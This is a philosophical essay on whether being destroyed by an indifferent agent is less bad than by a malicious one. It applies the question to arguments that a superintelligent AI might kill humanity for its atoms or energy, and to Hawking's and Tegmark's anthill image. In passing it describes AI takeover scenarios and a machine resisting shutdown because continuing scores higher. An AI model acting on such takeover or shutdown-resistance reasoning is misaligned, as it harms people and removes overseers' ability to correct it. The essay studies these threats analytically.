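# Indifference and malice as the attitude behind being destroyed

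## What is being compared

Indifference and malice are two attitudes that an agent can have towards the people it destroys. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have made the contrast familiar through two images. *But why would the AI kill us* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, who described a machine that neither hates you nor loves you but has another use for your atoms. The physicist Stephen Hawking described someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it lies in the area to be flooded, in an answer reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015).

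Both men meant their images as warnings, but the images also raise a moral question that does not depend on how likely such an event is. If the victims die either way, is it less bad to be killed by an agent that ignores them than by one that hates them, or is it just as bad? Or does ignoring them add a wrong of its own?

The comparison only works if the outcome is held fixed, because an agent's attitude ordinarily changes what happens. Someone who hates you will come looking for you, may draw out the pain, and will try again if you get away. Someone who kills you as a by-product of other work stops when the work is done, and may do it another way if that is easier. People who fear a torturer more than a careless driver may be responding only to these differences. So the victims, their deaths and their pain have to be the same in both cases. The pain includes any distress at knowing what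 the killer thinks of them, so either that knowledge hurts equally in both cases or the victims die without it.

### Four senses of "worse"

With that much fixed, "worse" can still mean four things:

- worse for the victim, who loses more or suffers more;
- a graver wrong to the victim, who has a stronger complaint against the agent, whatever the size of the loss;
- harder to justify, because the reasons in favour of the act fall further short of the reasons against it;
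- more blameworthy in the agent, because the act shows a worse quality of will, which is the philosophers' term for the goodwill, ill will or lack of concern towards others that an action shows.

A doctor has one course of a drug and six dying patients. Five of them need a fifth of it each, and the sixth, a man she has known for years, needs all of it. She treats the five and he dies. In one version she grieves over the choice. In another she has long wanted him dead and treats the five because doing so will kill him. His death is no worse for him in the second version. The choice is also no harder to justify, since saving five lives rather than one is as good a reason as before, whether or not she acted on it. But unlike the grieving doctor, she is open to blame.

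It is harder to say whether she has also wronged him more. He cannot complain about the result, because any fair doctor would have produced the same one. But he might complain that she counted his life against him when she owed him a decision that counted it in his favour.

If the doctor instead withholds the drug to sell it, she no longer has a justification and plainly wrongs the patient, although his death is the same. In another case, he is her only patient, and she takes all due care but injects him with water because the label was forged. Nothing about his condition justifies injecting water, yet nobody can blame her.

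Philosophers have focused most on the gap between justification and blame. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required. The essay reviews T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), which separates the permissibility of an act from the meaning of the way someone does it, and treats blame as a response to that meaning. Scanlon thinks that if a tactical bombing and a terrorist campaign kill the same number of noncombatants, the bombers' aims do not explain any difference in permissibility, though the moral difference seems to lie in those aims.

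Markoč (2016) defends a strict version of the same view in a doctoral dissertation. An intention may indicate what kind of person someone is, or whether they deserve praise or blame, but it is never in itself a reason why an act is permissible or forbidden. If so, a malicious killing and an indifferent one with the same outcome and the same reasons available are equally hard to justify, though the killers may deserve very different amounts of blame. "Equally bad" and "less bad" can therefore both be true of the same pair of killings, and two people who seem to disagree about them may mean "bad" in different senses.

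### Malice and indifference

From here on, "malice" means wanting someone to be harmed for its own sake. Wanting the harm only as a means to another goal, or accepting it as a side effect, doesn't count. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. A nephew who poisons his aunt for her money bears her no malice in this sense, since he would be just as content to get the money without harming her.

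Indifference is a state in which what happens to another makes no difference to what the agent thinks, feels or does. This definition follows the fullest recent account, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer's *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference* (2017). He separates this use of the word from two others, in which people call a thing "a matter of indifference" because it is unimportant, or call a referee indifferent because she is neutral between the teams. He defines indifference by contrast with concern. You are concerned about something if some state of yours changes depending on the state of that thing, and indifferent to it if that state of yours stays the same regardless. If you are comprehensively indifferent to the suffering of animals slaughtered for food, whether they suffer alters nothing in your thoughts, feelings or conduct.

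Lillehammer points out that a person can leave indifference through either affection or hostility. A hater, like a friend, cares how the other person fares, so malice is not an extreme degree of indifference with mild dislike somewhere in between. The hater is disappointed if the victim recovers or escapes, while an indifferent killer is not.

Indifference on this account is also indifference in a particular respect. If you go for a walk whatever the weather but prefer not to get wet, rain makes no difference to what you do but some difference to how you feel. Within a given respect, though, indifference is all or nothing. A general who regrets the deaths of villagers but shells the village anyway is not indifferent to them, because their lives had some weight with him, even if other considerations outweighed it. The villagers still die, just as they would have if he had never thought about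 them. Much of what people call indifference in the powerful may be outweighed concern of this kind, and the comparison with malice will look different depending on whether it involves this concern or true indifference.

Lillehammer holds that individuals, groups, institutions and perhaps whole social systems can be indifferent, and he finds "nothing essentially human" in the idea. For a thing to qualify, we must be able to describe it as acting for reasons or having a purpose, in a way that makes it a suitable target of ethical criticism. A heart has a function, but it is not a suitable target of such criticism. He draws no strict line between what qualifies and what does not, so his account leaves open whether any machine qualifies.

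### Not noticing and not caring

Lillehammer divides indifference into an absence of awareness and an absence of concern. Someone can be indifferent to a colleague's pain by never noticing it, or by attending to it in a cold and calculating way. This report calls the first form unawareness, in which the agent never notices the victim, and the second unconcern, in which the agent notices the victim but gives the victim's fate no weight. Unawareness need not be directed at anyone, and an unaware agent may have no beliefs about whether the victim exists. Unconcern is always directed at someone in particular, whom the agent has, consciously or not, excluded from what it cares about.

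Unawareness is often more innocent than indifference, but failing to notice something can also be a symptom of not caring about it, because a person who does not care has little reason to find out. In Lillehammer's example, someone who does not care what oil exploration does to the environment has less incentive to look into the arguments. The agent's ignorance is a poor excuse in such a case.

To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what the agent would do in different circumstances. Suppose you ignore a man's sadness while he bears it in silence. You might still respond if he complained, asked for your help, or offered to pay you. In Lillehammer's examples, one person pays attention as soon as he hears the complaint, another ignores complaints but responds to a direct request, and a third responds only to money. The third may seem truly indifferent to the sadness and concerned only with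 the payment, but Lillehammer asks what we should then say about a diligent psychiatrist. He offers no rule for how many prompts a person must fail to respond to before we can call him indifferent. Where we draw the line may depend on what we think the situation demanded of the person, so calling someone indifferent can already be partly a moral judgement.

That makes it somewhat harder to treat indifference as a plain description. This is less of a problem when someone's life is at stake. An agent that hears and understands its victims' pleas and carries on without any internal change is indifferent on almost any choice of prompts.

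Applied to killers, the test separates attitudes that look the same from outside. Suppose two agents have not noticed the people in their path. If one would stop on hearing a shout and the other would not, only the first was merely unaware. Offering a killer something in exchange for your life can distinguish unconcern from malice. An unconcerned killer will spare you for anything it values more than the work your death would have served. A malicious killer wants your death itself, so an offer would have to make up for losing that, and it might accept none. These differences remain even when the actual deaths are identical. They also make it easy to mistake a judgement about danger for a judgement about wrong, because an agent that would have been harder to stop is more dangerous.

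### From indifference to disregard

Most indifference is blameless. Lillehammer describes it as most people's default condition toward most things, because we are ignorant of most facts about the universe and can hardly be concerned about them. Even an unusually committed person is therefore indifferent to most things in most ways. Indifference to something close at hand can also be blameless. Lillehammer remarks in *Who Is My Neighbour?* (2014) that a university admissions tutor does nothing wrong by paying no attention to applicants' dietary preferences. His companion paper, *Minding your own business?* (2014), covers the ethically acceptable forms of indifference.

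Indifference therefore becomes a moral charge only with a further premise. *Who Is My Neighbour?* illustrates this with the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a man whom robbers have left for dead. Perhaps they were too intent on their destination to notice him. Lillehammer calls this blinkered indifference, and it is a vice when the errand was not important enough to justify the lack of concern. Or perhaps they saw him and classed him among people intrinsically unworthy of concern. This is negating indifference, the wrongful denial of a status that its object merits. A man who treads on autumn leaves on his way home correctly judges that what lies in his path does not matter. The priest's state of mind may be just the same, but his judgment is wrong because the injured man does matter.

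Disregard, then, means giving no weight to someone who has a claim to be given weight. The word covers the negating traveller, and also the blinkered one if he ought to have looked. It presupposes that the victim has moral status, meaning that his interests must be counted for his own sake, and that his claim holds against this particular agent. A skier buried by an avalanche has moral status, but nobody would accuse the avalanche of disregarding him, because he has no claim against it. Anyone who accuses a machine of disregard would have to show that it is more like the priest than the avalanche in this respect.

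Malice differs from disregard in kind, not just degree, because the hater gives weight to the victim's suffering and counts it as a reason in favour of harming them. Lillehammer notices the same distinction in racist language. When people describe others as vermin whose very existence is undesirable, the attitude that naturally goes with the description is aversion or hostility rather than indifference.

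None of this yet ranks indifference against malice. Michael Slote, a leading defender of the ethics of care, holds that actions displaying "indifference or malice" towards relevant others count as wrong or bad. The word "relevant" brings in the premise about status, and the "or" does not rank the two attitudes. Lillehammer, who discusses the passage, places a person who does her duty reluctantly above one who fails in it from malice or from indifference, but he does not rank those two failures against each other there.

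### Three candidate answers

The first candidate answer is that indifference is less bad than malice. Anyone who gives this answer must say in which sense. It is hard to argue that malice is worse for the victim, since the death and the pain are the same, though a philosopher who thinks that an undiscovered betrayal harms the person betrayed could try to argue the same about undiscovered hatred. The case therefore has to rest on wrong, justification or blame, and on the attitude itself rather than the greater danger a malicious agent poses. It must explain why wanting someone's death is worse than giving it no weight, when neither attitude offers the person any protection.

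Those who answer "equally bad" can argue for it in two ways. They can argue that attitudes have no bearing on the sense of "worse" in question. Markoč's thesis, if sound, establishes this for justification but not for blame, where he allows that intentions may count. Or they can grant that attitudes matter and argue that malice and indifference both fail, to the same degree, to give the victim's life its due weight. Either way, they need to explain why so many people feel a difference. An obvious possible explanation is that people confuse wrongness with danger.

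The remaining answer is that disregard is a distinct wrong. On this view, an agent that gives its victims no weight wrongs them in a way that goes beyond killing them and differs in kind from what a hater does. The idea that victims can have a complaint separate from their injury usually starts from P. F. Strawson's example of a trodden hand, which may hurt as much when the treading is accidental as when it is contemptuous. A defender of this answer must show that the victims had a claim on this agent's attention, and then say what they lost by being ignored that victims of hatred did not lose. Even then, the wrong could be smaller or greater than that of malice, or the two might not lie on one scale at all.

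## An AI that wants your atoms, and one that hates you

Yudkowsky writes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The chapter is in a collection on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. It existed in draft by 31 August 2006, the date on its Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향* (2006).

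The sentence about atoms comes from a passage about a machine capable of rearranging all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky argues that such power is fatal to us, even if the machine wishes us no harm, unless it considers what happens to living things and people when it chooses what to make. Elsewhere in the chapter he describes natural selection in nearly the same words: it is not friendly, it does not hate you, and it will not leave you alone. He meant this as a warning against reading human motives into a process that has none. But nobody has a complaint against natural selection. The sentence about atoms describes a hazard if the AI resembles natural selection in that respect, but an attitude that its victims could resent if the AI resembles a person. Yudkowsky did not need to decide between them, because the AI would kill you in both cases.

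### How later writers used the sentence

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put the same idea under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismiss the idea of a "robot rebellion", in which AIs come to resent their low status as a primate might, as science fiction. They think the more plausible danger is that AIs may have other uses for scarce resources that people need. AIs that could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy would probably do so if that served their goals better than keeping people alive. In this version, people would die because AIs had taken the energy they live on, even if the AIs never used their atoms.

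In 2016 Yudkowsky put four statements to the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sceptical of the danger from AI, and asked which of them he denied. One restated the sentence about atoms in economic terms: a machine built to maximise paperclips doesn't hate you, but it could make paperclips out of you, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan replied only "Agree." But he rejected the claim that AI might gain capability very rapidly, and he thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since humanity is not automatically nice either. He did find dangerously "un-nice" AIs plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build them on purpose.

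Eden (2016) wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for policy makers, and one of its main conclusions is that the risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence. He says that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed writers on the subject reject the idea of a robot uprising. He rejects it on grounds of parsimony, since we have no need to suppose that human emotions will appear spontaneously in a machine. He then stretches the word "indifference" to cover a well-meaning superintelligence that does not understand what people value, and so might put us all on hallucinogenic drugs for our own good. That machine is not indifferent by Lillehammer's definition, because its understanding of our welfare greatly affects what it does, even though it is mistaken about what our welfare consists in.

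In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would want things that have nothing to do with our welfare, and that we would die as it pursued them.

Recent writers tend to use the idea to drop the question of attitude altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because the answer would explain little about how the harm happens. They ask instead what objectives a system pursues, what actions it can take, and whether people can still intervene. They apply this even to a machine that resists being switched off. If its criterion for choosing actions assigns a higher expected value to continuing than to stopping, it has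 an incentive to resist, whatever its attitude to the person switching it off. They add that finding such an incentive in an idealised model does not show that any actual system would act on it.

This is a reasonable account of causes. Hatred is not necessary for the deaths, so people who want to prevent them should not spend their time looking for it. But the account does not settle how indifference compares morally with malice. An investigator who rules out arson after a fire in a block of flats has not yet considered whether the landlord did wrong by ignoring the wiring, or how his wrong compares with an arsonist's. Yudkowsky's "the AI does not hate you" can also sound like a plea for leniency, as "I had nothing against him" is in ordinary life. He wrote it to take away the false comfort of thinking that a machine with nothing against us would leave us alone.

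### A model of the weighing

A small model, devised for this report, illustrates the difference between the two attitudes more exactly.

An agent can gain g by taking something that people need, which makes them lose h. The agent multiplies their loss by a weight w, which represents how much it cares about what happens to them, and takes the thing whenever g > w × h. Gains and losses are on the same scale, so an agent with w = 1 counts a loss to others as heavily as an equal loss to itself. Let g = 1 and h = 1,000,000.

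| Weight w | w × h | What the agent does | Cost at which it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000011 | 1.1 | Spares them | Spares them even at no cost |
| 0.0000005 | 0.5 | Takes | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | Takes | 1 |
| −0.0000005 | −0.5 | Takes | 1.5 |
| −1 | −1,000,000 | Takes | 1,000,001 |

The break-even weight is g divided by h, which is one-millionth. An agent with a weight just above that spares everyone, although it values them only about a millionth as much as itself. At w = 0 their loss doesn't count, so even the smallest gain is enough, whether h is a million or a trillion. If w is negative, their loss counts in favour of taking, so the agent would go ahead even if it gained nothing or lost something itself.

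In this report, malice is a weight below zero, and unconcern is a weight of exactly zero. An unaware agent may have a weight of 1 but count no loss because it doesn't know anyone is there. It behaves like an unconcerned agent until somebody tells it about the people. The second row of the table describes an agent that cares, but too little, like the general who regrets the deaths of the villagers he shells.

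The model leaves a good deal out. No value of w describes someone who would refuse to kill no matter what she gained, because she is not trading gains against losses. An agent may also give different people different weights.

An agent with w = 0 would have sufficient reason to take the atoms in our bodies even if they added almost nothing to what it already had. Eight billion people with an average weight of 60 kilograms come to about 480 billion kilograms, while the Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. An agent that already had the rest of the planet would therefore increase its stock by only about eight parts in a hundred trillion by taking us as well.

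This holds only if g is a net gain, meaning the atoms are worth more to the agent than the trouble of collecting them. Soares makes the same point about energy in *But why would the AI kill us*. A completely indifferent AI, he argues, can take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as it gets more out of the biosphere than it spends on getting it. Soares was replying to the common objection that an AI would go to the Sun instead, because the Sun has vastly more energy than the Earth's living things.

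He also gives a reason unrelated to atoms or energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another that might rival the first, and taking people apart may be easier than guarding against that. An AI that killed us for this reason would still be indifferent to us, but it would be unconcerned rather than unaware, because it would have noticed us and thought about us carefully.

### What being killed reveals

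If people know only that the agent took what they needed, and roughly what it gained (g) and what they lost (h), they can infer that the weight it gave them, w, was less than g/h. This gives them an upper limit on w but no lower limit.

How informative the limit is depends on how much the AI gains by killing us. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of the gain would come from speed, because keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. When the gain is so small, he argues, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on helping aliens or treating fictional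 characters well.

In the model, the agent's total resources count as 1. If it kills everyone to gain a trillionth, then w × h was less than a trillionth, so the agent cared less about everything humanity stood to lose than about a trillionth of what it owned. If it kills everyone to gain a half, we learn only that w × h was less than a half, so it may still have cared a fair amount. Christiano thinks that an AI at war with other AIs might be in the second position, because a lead of a few days could win it a much larger share of everything. Victims of such a war could infer much less about the AI's attitude towards them than people killed for a trillionth.

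Even the tightest limit doesn't show that w was zero, since a slightly positive weight or any negative one would have led to the same result. One reason Christiano gives for why an AI might kill us is that it may "just not like humans very much". He thinks an AI might not care at all and kill us incidentally for the resources, but he considers this less likely than a war between AIs, killings by a weak AI during a takeover, or an AI with other preferences that conflict with our survival.

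In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because it would have to give up so little. Leaving the Earth enough sunlight would take about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. But that refusal is weaker evidence of indifference than a killing would be. If the money matters a hundred times as much to you as to Arnault, his refusal shows only that he gives your interests less than a hundredth of the weight he gives his own. We could infer that he gives them practically no weight only if he kept the $77.18 when it would save your life, and plenty of people who turn down requests for money would pay in that case.

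In his answer to Christiano, Soares raises the complication that an AI might care slightly about something resembling humans and replace us with an improved copy. Such an AI would care about a type of thing and not at all about the particular people it replaced, though an observer might call it fond of humanity. Soares counts this as an outcome in which the AI kills us, and anyone asking how the AI regarded its victims should do the same.

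People who know only that an agent is killing them for a tiny gain can tell that it gives their welfare almost no positive weight, but not whether it is indifferent to them or hates them. To find out, they would need to know what it does when killing no longer brings that gain.

### A machine that hates

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is about AM, a machine that began as the computers the great powers built to run a world war. It became conscious, killed nearly everyone, and kept five people alive. When the story opens, AM has been torturing them underground for 109 years. It starves them, alters their bodies and minds, and prevents them from dying of old age or killing themselves.

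AM hates the whole human species because people gave it a mind and enormous power but no way to live. It can think, but it cannot go anywhere or belong anywhere. Near the end, the narrator, Ted, sees a chance that AM has overlooked. He and a woman named Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM can keep people alive but cannot revive the dead. Furious, it takes revenge on Ted by turning him into a soft, slow creature with no mouth and no means of hurting itself.

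AM has no use for the five people except to make them suffer. It spends effort on them for more than a century, which a machine with w = 0 would never do without getting something else in return. The story also shows that the model was too simple in treating h as given. An agent with a negative weight has a reason to choose whichever action makes h largest, and that may not be killing. AM experiences its prisoners' deaths as a loss because death frees them from suffering.

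This makes AM an extreme but imperfect contrast to the machine that wants your atoms. AM hates people for what they did to it, and some readers may sympathize a little with its complaint. A machine that hated people for no reason would be a purer example of malice. Still, Ellison's story separates hatred from every practical motive, since AM wants nothing the five survivors could give it.

### The argument from outcomes

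The usual argument that malice is worse than indifference relies on differences like these. One is that a malicious agent will accept a loss to do harm. The last column of the table gives the cost at which each agent would stop. A defence that costs 2 units to break through protects people from the indifferent agent, which stops at 1, but not from the agent with a weight of −1, which carries on until the cost reaches 1,000,001. Many ordinary protections, such as locks, fines and distance, work by making harm unprofitable, so they work much less well against someone who counts the harm itself as a gain.

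A malicious agent may also prefer tormenting people to killing them, as AM does. An indifferent agent has no reason to prolong anyone's pain unless the pain, or something that causes it, is useful.

A malicious agent also can't be satisfied by getting its resources elsewhere. Readers who commented on Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky argued that an AI would get more from dark matter than from our atoms, or would find space a better environment for its projects and ignore us. Soares's answer about the Sun suggests that this is only partly reassuring, because having more resources elsewhere does not protect us if ours are still worth collecting. But they could be not worth collecting, for instance if the agent had already left and would have to come back for them. An indifferent agent would then leave us in peace, while a malicious one might come back anyway.

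Some people who study how to prevent the worst possible futures have taken such considerations seriously. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with malevolent traits who gain power can do immense harm, citing Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and that advanced technology could make such rulers even more dangerous. But they use "malevolent" more broadly than this report uses "malice", to cover the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad, which are Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Of these, only sadism clearly involves wanting others to suffer for its own sake. Psychopathy is largely callousness, and a Machiavellian harms people when it helps him. A ruler with those two traits might have a weight close to zero. The record of such tyrants is therefore evidence about a mixture of malice and indifference, and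 we can't tell from it how much of the harm was due to malice.

Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, use a narrower idea. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), they define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake, so spite is close to a weight below zero. Because the preference can be conditional, the definition leaves room for an agent like AM, whose hatred is a kind of revenge. The researchers mainly worry that spite could lead to catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs.

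The weighing model suggests one reason why it might. Suppose that two agents get payoffs x and y, and that each gives the other's payoff a weight of −1. The first agent values an outcome at x − y and the second values it at y − x. These values always add up to zero, so no agreement can raise both. If each agent gives the other's payoff a weight of zero instead, they can still trade, because both will accept any agreement that raises both x and y.

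The argument from outcomes has weaknesses, though, even before we hold the outcome fixed, because indifference can also produce long suffering. Eden observes that we keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, not because we want to enslave them. A pig in such a cage might be no better off than an animal kept by a sadist. An indifferent agent, then, sometimes prefers a miserable life for its victims to a quick death when they are useful to it.

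Hatred is also usually selective. A man may hate one family, giving its members a negative weight, and treat everyone else decently, giving them a positive one. Somebody who gives everyone a weight of zero is a threat to anyone who has something he could use. Eden's other example is the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction though nobody set out to exterminate it. Malice leads to worse outcomes than indifference when the two agents have the same power, goals and set of victims. But if the hater has a few enemies and the indifferent agent has the whole world in its way, the indifferent agent may well do more damage.

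### When the outcome is the same

Suppose two agents each kill the same million people, instantly and without pain, for a gain of 1. One gives the victims' loss a weight of zero. The other gives each unit of loss a weight of −0.0000001, so with h at 1,000,000 the deaths are worth an extra 0.1 to it. The second agent would have killed them for the gain alone, so its hatred changed only how much it liked the result.

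The differences cited in the argument from outcomes now disappear. The hater gave up nothing extra and tormented no one, and neither agent could have got the gain elsewhere. The hater would still have given up slightly more if killing had been harder, which would matter to anyone deciding which of the two to lock up, but this made no difference to the people who died. Someone who still thinks the hater did something worse must think so because of the attitude itself.

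The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a reason for thinking so in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines that you have had a car accident on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. The only person nearby is an old woman who is frightened of you and has locked herself in her bathroom. You could make her give you her car keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. Your friends' injuries are much worse than a twisted arm, so if only the results mattered, you ought to do it, but most people would hesitate.

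Nagel explains the hesitation by what aiming at something involves. If you aim at the child's pain, you have to treat any drop in it as something to correct, so if he doesn't cry out, you have a reason to twist harder. But evil should repel us, and if it guides our actions at all, it should guide them towards getting rid of it. A person who aims at evil is, in Nagel's phrase, "swimming head-on against the normative current". Nagel thinks the victim also has a special reason for outrage, because the action is directed against his good and doesn't just happen to damage it.

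This argument still holds when the outcome is fixed. The hater's aim is part of what it is doing, whether or not it has to correct its course. It counts the million deaths as a benefit in its reasons for acting, while the indifferent agent gives them no weight.

Nagel means his argument to cover people who aim at evil as a means, as well as people who act from malice. The person who twists the child's arm has no malice towards him and would be delighted to get the keys without hurting anybody. The nephew who poisons his aunt for her money is also guided by evil, because if she recovers he will have to increase the dose. Nagel's distinction is between harm that an agent aims at and harm that is a side effect. Which of these describes an AI that takes your atoms depends on whether taking them counts as using you, and Quinn's distinction between use and removal bears on that.

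Scanlon and Markoč would also resist Nagel's conclusion about what we may do, since they separate an agent's aim from whether the act is permissible. They could still accept much of his description as an explanation of why the hater deserves more blame.

The hardest step is showing that malice is worse than indifference. Nagel holds that evil should repel us, but it does not repel the indifferent agent either, which kills a million people for a gain of 1 without hesitating. We need the further premise that treating a reason as its opposite is worse than failing to see it as a reason. Nagel's argument does not establish this premise, though it is plausible. Many people would judge a doctor who prescribes a drug to make her patient worse more harshly than one who cannot be bothered to find out which drug her patient needs, even if both patients die.

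The premise can be understood in two ways, which give different answers about the pair of killers. On the first, how bad an attitude is depends on whether the weight it gives people is above or below zero. Any malice, however slight, makes the agent welcome its victims' deaths, so the hater is plainly worse. On the second, it depends on how far that weight falls short of what people deserve. Suppose the right weight is 1, as it would be for an agent that was impartial between itself and others. The indifferent agent falls short by 1 and the hater in the example by 1.0000001. AM, which would give up almost anything to make people suffer, falls short by far more. On this measure, deep hatred is much worse than indifference, but slight hatred is hardly worse at all, because nearly everything wrong with it is also wrong with indifference.

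## The engineer and the anthill

Hawking used the example of the ants in a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, in reply to a teacher. Her classes on AI and robotics kept ending in what she called "The Terminator Conversation", in which students brought up press reports about "evil AI" and she argued against them. She told them that software ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote, without motives, sentience or evil morality, and that the danger lies in how complex code that nobody fully understands behaves in unusual cases. She asked Hawking whether his views and hers could be reconciled, whether she was naive to dismiss evil AI, and what morals she should teach.

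In the answer that Tegmark reposted, Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the warnings. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and we would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with ours. He wrote that it would be "too bad for the ants" if you were in charge of a green energy project and there was an anthill in the region you were about to flood, even though you probably don't step on ants out of malice.

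Hawking's answer changes the teacher's picture. She was worried about code that goes wrong, while he was worried about a machine that achieves its goals. She also described software with no motives or sentience, but he compared it to a human engineer, who has both. An engineer can have duties to others and deserve blame. If the teacher is right about software, a dam that bursts by itself would be a closer comparison than the engineer who built it.

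Hawking reused the passage almost word for word in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, after his death. In the extract quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, the anthill passage follows his remark that superintelligent AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. On Reddit, he had made that remark to a different person. The extract does not mention the teacher, so its readers would not know that Hawking first wrote the anthill passage in reply to someone who doubted that software could have any attitude at all.

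### Tegmark's earlier version

The physicist Max Tegmark used the same image before Hawking did. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. In Scientific American's interview *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark asks the journalist David Pogue to imagine running a big hydroelectric plant and discovering an anthill in the flood zone just before turning the water on. Tegmark says it's tough luck for the ants because Pogue's goals differ from theirs and he is more powerful, not because he hates them.

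The interview appeared in the magazine's October 2015 issue. It accompanied a column, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), which a blog had copied by 22 September. Reddit's moderators collected questions for Hawking on 27 July, according to the archived copy, *Science AMA Series* by Hawking and r/Science AMAs (2023), and his answers appeared on 8 October. UPI (2015) reported that he spent weeks writing them, so he may have written about the ants before the magazine came out.

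Tegmark (2015) gave an even earlier version in *Let's Get Prepared!*, writing that most of us have nothing against ants, but that when an anthill stands where we want a hydroelectric dam, it is "too bad for the ants". He was answering the website Edge's question for 2015 and called his institute "newly formed", which suggests that he wrote the piece early that year. Hawking probably took the image from Tegmark, since the two knew each other's work on AI and the wording is so close, though neither seems to have said so.

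### What the engineer knows

Hawking doesn't say whether his engineer has seen the anthill, but Tegmark's engineer finds it while he can still stop, and goes ahead. Tegmark tells it the same way in a later video for the website Big Think, where the engineer notices the anthill just as he is about to flood the valley. So Hawking's engineer may be unaware of the ants, while Tegmark's either doesn't care about them or feels some regret but values the dam more.

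Hawking's engineer and Tegmark's differ less than they seem to. Anyone who floods a valley knows there are ants in it. Hawking's engineer just doesn't know about this particular anthill, because he had no reason to look. Tegmark's engineer knows about it and goes ahead anyway. If Hawking's engineer would have done the same, he didn't care about the ants either, and the two men differ only in whether they knew about the anthill.

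Tegmark's engineer also learns about the anthill only when the plant is ready and a large region is waiting for its electricity, so he has strong reasons not to stop. We can therefore infer little from his decision about how much weight he gives the ants. We would learn more if he could move the nest with a shovel in ten minutes and didn't bother.

Most people would probably excuse him even then. They would probably also do so if he were flooding the valley to make himself a boating lake rather than to supply green energy. If so, they excuse him because the victims are ants, not because saving them is expensive or his project is important.

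Tegmark begins the interview by asking Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk just for kicks, and Pogue says no. Many people would think worse of someone who did, although they see nothing wrong with the engineer, who kills thousands. But if ants have no moral status, neither person wrongs them. So part of our dislike of malice may come from judging the sort of person who enjoys destroying things, or from worrying about what he will destroy next, and have nothing to do with the victim. This supports the view that malice makes an agent more blameworthy, but not the view that it wrongs the victim more.

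### How people kill animals without meaning to

Hawking and Tegmark both rely on a human practice that their readers take for granted. David Fraser and his colleague A. M. MacRae, animal welfare researchers at the University of British Columbia, divide the ways people affect animals into four types. Fraser and MacRae (2011), in *Four types of activities that affect animals*, list:

- keeping animals, for example as pets or on farms;
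- harming them deliberately, through slaughter, hunting, pest control or toxicology tests;
- harming them directly but unintentionally, through activities such as growing crops, transport and lighting at night;
- harming them indirectly, by disturbing ecosystems, for example through habitat destruction, pollution or climate change.

Flooding the valley does unintended harm, both directly to the ants that drown and indirectly to a bird that later starves because the valley is gone.

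None of the four types is malice. Even in the deliberate category, people who run slaughterhouses or test chemicals on animals rarely want suffering for its own sake. Sadists account for a tiny part of the harm people do to animals.

Fraser and MacRae say that animal welfare science and animal ethics have traditionally focused on the keeping of animals and on deliberate harm to them. They think the challenges with unintended and indirect harm are to understand what harm people cause, motivate people to recognise and avoid it, and find less harmful ways of reaching the same goals. Understanding the harm remedies unawareness, but someone who is unconcerned also needs a motive to avoid it.

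Hugh Finn, a legal scholar, and Nahiid Stephens, a veterinary pathologist, reviewed the evidence on what land clearing in Australia does to animals. In *The invisible harm* (2017), they argue that people who make environmental decisions either ignore the harm to individual animals or consider it only indirectly.

Researchers estimate how many animals land clearing kills by multiplying the number of hectares cleared by published figures for how many mammals, birds and reptiles live on a hectare of each kind of land. They assume that nearly all of the animals die. A 2003 report on Queensland used this method to estimate roughly 100 million deaths a year from 1997 to 1999, when landholders were clearing about 445,900 hectares a year. A 2007 report on New South Wales estimated more than 104 million deaths from the 639,930 hectares that the state approved for clearing between 1998 and 2005.

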